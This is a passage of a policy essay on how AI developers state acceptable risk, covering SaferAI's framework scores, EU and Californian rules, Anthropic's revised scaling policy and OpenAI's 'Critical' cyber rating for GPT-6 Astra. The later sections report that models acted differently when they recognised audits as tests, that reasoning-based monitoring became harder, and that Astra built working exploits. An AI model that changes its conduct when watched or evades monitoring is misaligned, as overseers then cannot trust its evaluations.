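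The estimates may also be too low. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may produce lower bounds, because analysts can model only a few of the ways in which harm could occur. A company could wrongly declare a model safe because the risk from the few scenarios it had studied totalled less than its tolerance. For this reason, they consider such estimates poorly suited to setting thresholds and better suited to comparing safeguards. Two risk models can disagree about total damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. This is a good argument for building risk models, but it does little to help a company apply a risk tolerance, because a ranking of safeguards doesn't show when the company has enough of them.

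A rough estimate is often good enough, depending on how far it is from the limit. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert's answers imply that the assumed AI would add about 29 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm attack, and the median superforecaster's imply about 10 points. Under a 1% tolerance for added risk, safeguards would have to stop about 97% of it on the experts' figures and 90% on the superforecasters'. Either estimate would rule out releasing the model without safeguards, although the two differ by a factor of three. Under a 10% tolerance, the disagreement would determine whether safeguards were needed at all, because they would have to stop about two-thirds of the added risk on the experts' figures and none of it on the superforecasters'.

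A company can also require the top of the estimated range, not just the middle, to fall below its tolerance, so that uncertainty counts against release. Jackson and colleagues likewise think that thresholds may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. Such a rule would hold back some safe models, and could hold back many if the ranges were as wide as those in the worm study, but it would give companies a reason to pay for better evidence. Without it, a company could pick whichever summary of the estimates suited it. In the ransomware study, a few very high possibilities pulled the human experts' average above the middle half of their range, so a company that compared only the median with its tolerance could pass even though the average exceeded the limit.

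## 2025 to 2026: what companies say about acceptable risk

SaferAI's method requires someone to state a risk tolerance first. When SaferAI rated the companies again in July 2025, Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. That December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined in more detail what twelve companies had promised. A revised version followed in 2026.

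Researchers at SaferAI scored each safety framework on 65 criteria. A company gets 0% for not addressing a criterion, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 25% for a partial answer and 50% for a moderately detailed one. Scores of 75% and above require substantial detail. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

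Three companies stood out on risk tolerance, though none of them did well:

| Company | Score on risk tolerance | Harm the company describes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | A list of "catastrophic outcomes", such as widespread economic damage from scams |
| OpenAI | 16% | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | 13% | "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from certain kinds of attack |
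| Google DeepMind | Below 10% | "heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition |

OpenAI and xAI put numbers on how severe a harm would be, but none of the twelve companies states what probability of such a harm it would accept. A developer could publish OpenAI's definition word for word whether it accepted a 1 in 10 or a 1 in a million chance per year of killing thousands of people. The FAA, by contrast, defines a catastrophic failure condition and also requires that it be extremely improbable.

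Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, but only 10% for combining severity with probability. Meta received the 10% for expressing a hope that researchers would get better at quantifying risks and benefits. For misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, Google DeepMind set exploratory capability levels and wrote that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria".

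Companies could fix many of their other weaknesses by copying each other. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 75% on governance but only 28% on the part of the study that includes risk tolerance, because no framework contains a good example to copy. Almost no company described seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept or explained why its limits should differ from those in other industries.

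The study has several weaknesses. It covers what companies write, which may be better or worse than what they do. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the test results its framework had promised. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company had a given process, but not whether the process was good. They took their criteria from Campos and colleagues, so a company that rejects numerical tolerances on principle would score badly however carefully it managed risk. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Comparing the scores with SaferAI's October 2024 ratings wouldn't measure progress, because the earlier ratings also drew on research papers and on system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model.

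Most of these problems affect the scores more than the finding about probability. Anyone can open a framework and look for a figure.

### What European and Californian law require

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its July 2025 Code of Practice. Under "systemic risk acceptance criteria", the Code requires signatories to explain how they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For the main dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. Estimates of risk are optional. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.

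Tiers defined by capability therefore take a form the Code allows. But the company must also justify why using them keeps risk acceptable, which seems hard to do well without some idea of how much risk is too much. The EU's AI Office could use this requirement to ask companies to state a risk tolerance. If it instead accepted a capability threshold and a list of safeguards as sufficient justification, European law would not close the gap that SaferAI complains about. Companies send these frameworks to the AI Office, so outsiders may not see how strictly it assesses them.

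California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. They must describe the thresholds they use to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The legislators quantified the severity of harm but described its likelihood only in words, much as the companies had.

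California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The possibility of fines gives companies a reason to stay vague. If a company promised to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% a year, the state could ask for its estimates and compare them with that figure, whereas a promise of "appropriate" safeguards would be much harder to enforce.

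### Anthropic drops its promise about absolute risk

Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) to keep the risks from its own models "below acceptable levels", whatever other companies did. It removed that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0.

Anthropic gives its main reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It says the danger to the public depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says the situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

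Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the rewrite. It had found that models often came close to a capability threshold without clearly passing it. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards that future models might need looked impossible for one company to build alone.

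Anthropic now has one list of safeguards it plans to maintain regardless of what its competitors do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not quantify "significantly," and its 2023 limit on added risk also relied on an adverb.

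The company has also dropped the figures it used in 2023 to describe a catastrophe. It now refers to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the old promise. For each danger, the company assesses the residual risk in absolute terms. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

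Under a risk tolerance, a company stops when the risk passes a limit, however useful the model is. If the company instead weighs risks against benefits each time, it can accept more risk when it expects more benefit, and it estimates those benefits while earning money from the model. There is a reasonable case for considering benefits, since a model that helps to develop vaccines may save more lives than it endangers. But the people who bear the risk may not be those who benefit, and Anthropic makes the comparison after it knows how its model turned out.

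Williams and Freund give the policy a mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI. Their initial reaction was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. They think this makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a critical Risk Report would have the same effect.

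Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's policy change after studying it closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the earlier policy allowed exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened this to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They would rather see a company explain its constraints openly than maintain a promise it is unlikely to honour. They add that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

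That argument is persuasive about the pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't state a risk tolerance. A company can say how much risk it considers acceptable for society and admit that competition may lead it to exceed that level. Anthropic similarly publishes recommendations for the industry without promising to follow them on its own. If it also published a numerical tolerance, readers of its Risk Reports could see how far the industry had exceeded it.

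### How comparison with competitors can hide rising risk

If industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic may partly justify going ahead by arguing that its own models add relatively little to the risk from other companies' models. This means assessing marginal risk against a baseline that includes competitors, which Anthropic had ruled out for misuse in 2023. Other companies make similar allowances. Stelling and colleagues found a marginal risk clause in OpenAI's framework, and Meta promises to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios.

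The objection is that every company can pass such a test while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe is 1% a year, and five companies each release a model that raises the current chance by a tenth. After one round of releases the chance is about 1.6%, and after three rounds it is about 4.2%. Each company could truthfully say that its latest model made little difference. If all five models offer an attacker the same help, the problem is worse, because withdrawing any one of them would not reduce the risk and each company could put its own marginal risk at zero.

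Anthropic has partly answered this objection. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic must describe its competitors' models and safeguards, and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. If Anthropic keeps these promises, readers of its reports should be able to see when total risk rises. But the policy names no level of industry-wide risk at which the company must stop, so total risk could still rise without limit.

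As a partial exception, Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has or will soon have a model that can automate its own AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until the company can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's change to justify weakening their own commitments, without publishing anything like a Risk Report.

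### Claude Mythos 5.2: a "low" risk

Anthropic's recent ratings show how a company can accept more risk without crossing any stated limit. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5, changing the misalignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. By September, when it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It said that incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It kept the rating at "low" later that month in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and in November for Mythos 5.2.

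If "very low" meant a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and "low" meant 1 in 1,000, Anthropic accepted ten times as much risk in September as in June. If the words meant 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, it accepted twice as much. The ratings alone don't show which is closer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the argument into many smaller claims, but it grades these in words too, such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". This makes the argument's weak points easier for critics to find, but it doesn't help them combine the claims, because words like "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" can't be multiplied.

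Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing that its assessment had worsened and explaining why. But its policy does not specify whether a rating of "moderate" would have stopped the release.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low but describes Anthropic's assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes": the company collects test results, sees that the new model is somewhat better than the last, then decides whether it has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to say in advance which results on its biological tests would change its decision. In one of those tests, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated risk tolerance, there is no agreed way to weigh these two results.

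The ratings also rest on tests that a model may recognise as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction. A careful assessor would widen the range of possible risk to reflect this, but a one-word rating can't show that added uncertainty.

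### GPT-6 Astra: a "Critical" capability

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, the first time it had given a model that rating. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led tests, and built working exploits for them. OpenAI also reported that monitoring the model through its written reasoning, which developers use to spot bad behaviour, had become substantially harder.

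Anthropic used "low" to describe the risk that remains from misaligned models after its precautions, while OpenAI used "Critical" to describe what Astra can do. The more alarming word therefore doesn't necessarily mean a greater remaining risk.

The rating had consequences. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had paused the model about a month before its release because it triggered the company's safety protocols. *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean developers' forum's summary of OpenAI's announcement, explains that a Critical rating also requires OpenAI to have safeguards during development as well as before release. The pause is evidence that capability thresholds affect what OpenAI does, since the company interrupted work on its most valuable new product.

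OpenAI can't use a capability threshold to decide when to resume. Under its Preparedness Framework, staff report on the safeguards needed to "minimize the risk of severe harm", an internal advisory group assesses the residual risk, and the company's leaders decide. The word "minimize" doesn't specify how low the risk must be. Taken literally, it would forbid the release of any dangerous model, because keeping the model private would further reduce the risk from its users. OpenAI evidently judged the remaining risk acceptable when it released Astra, but its framework sets no maximum probability against which anyone could check that judgement.

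In November OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so a later model could be much better at hacking and get the same rating. Since the EU's Code calls for at least one tier that a model has not yet reached, a signatory in this position would need to define a new one. It could describe a still more dangerous ability or use the Code's option of including an estimate of risk.
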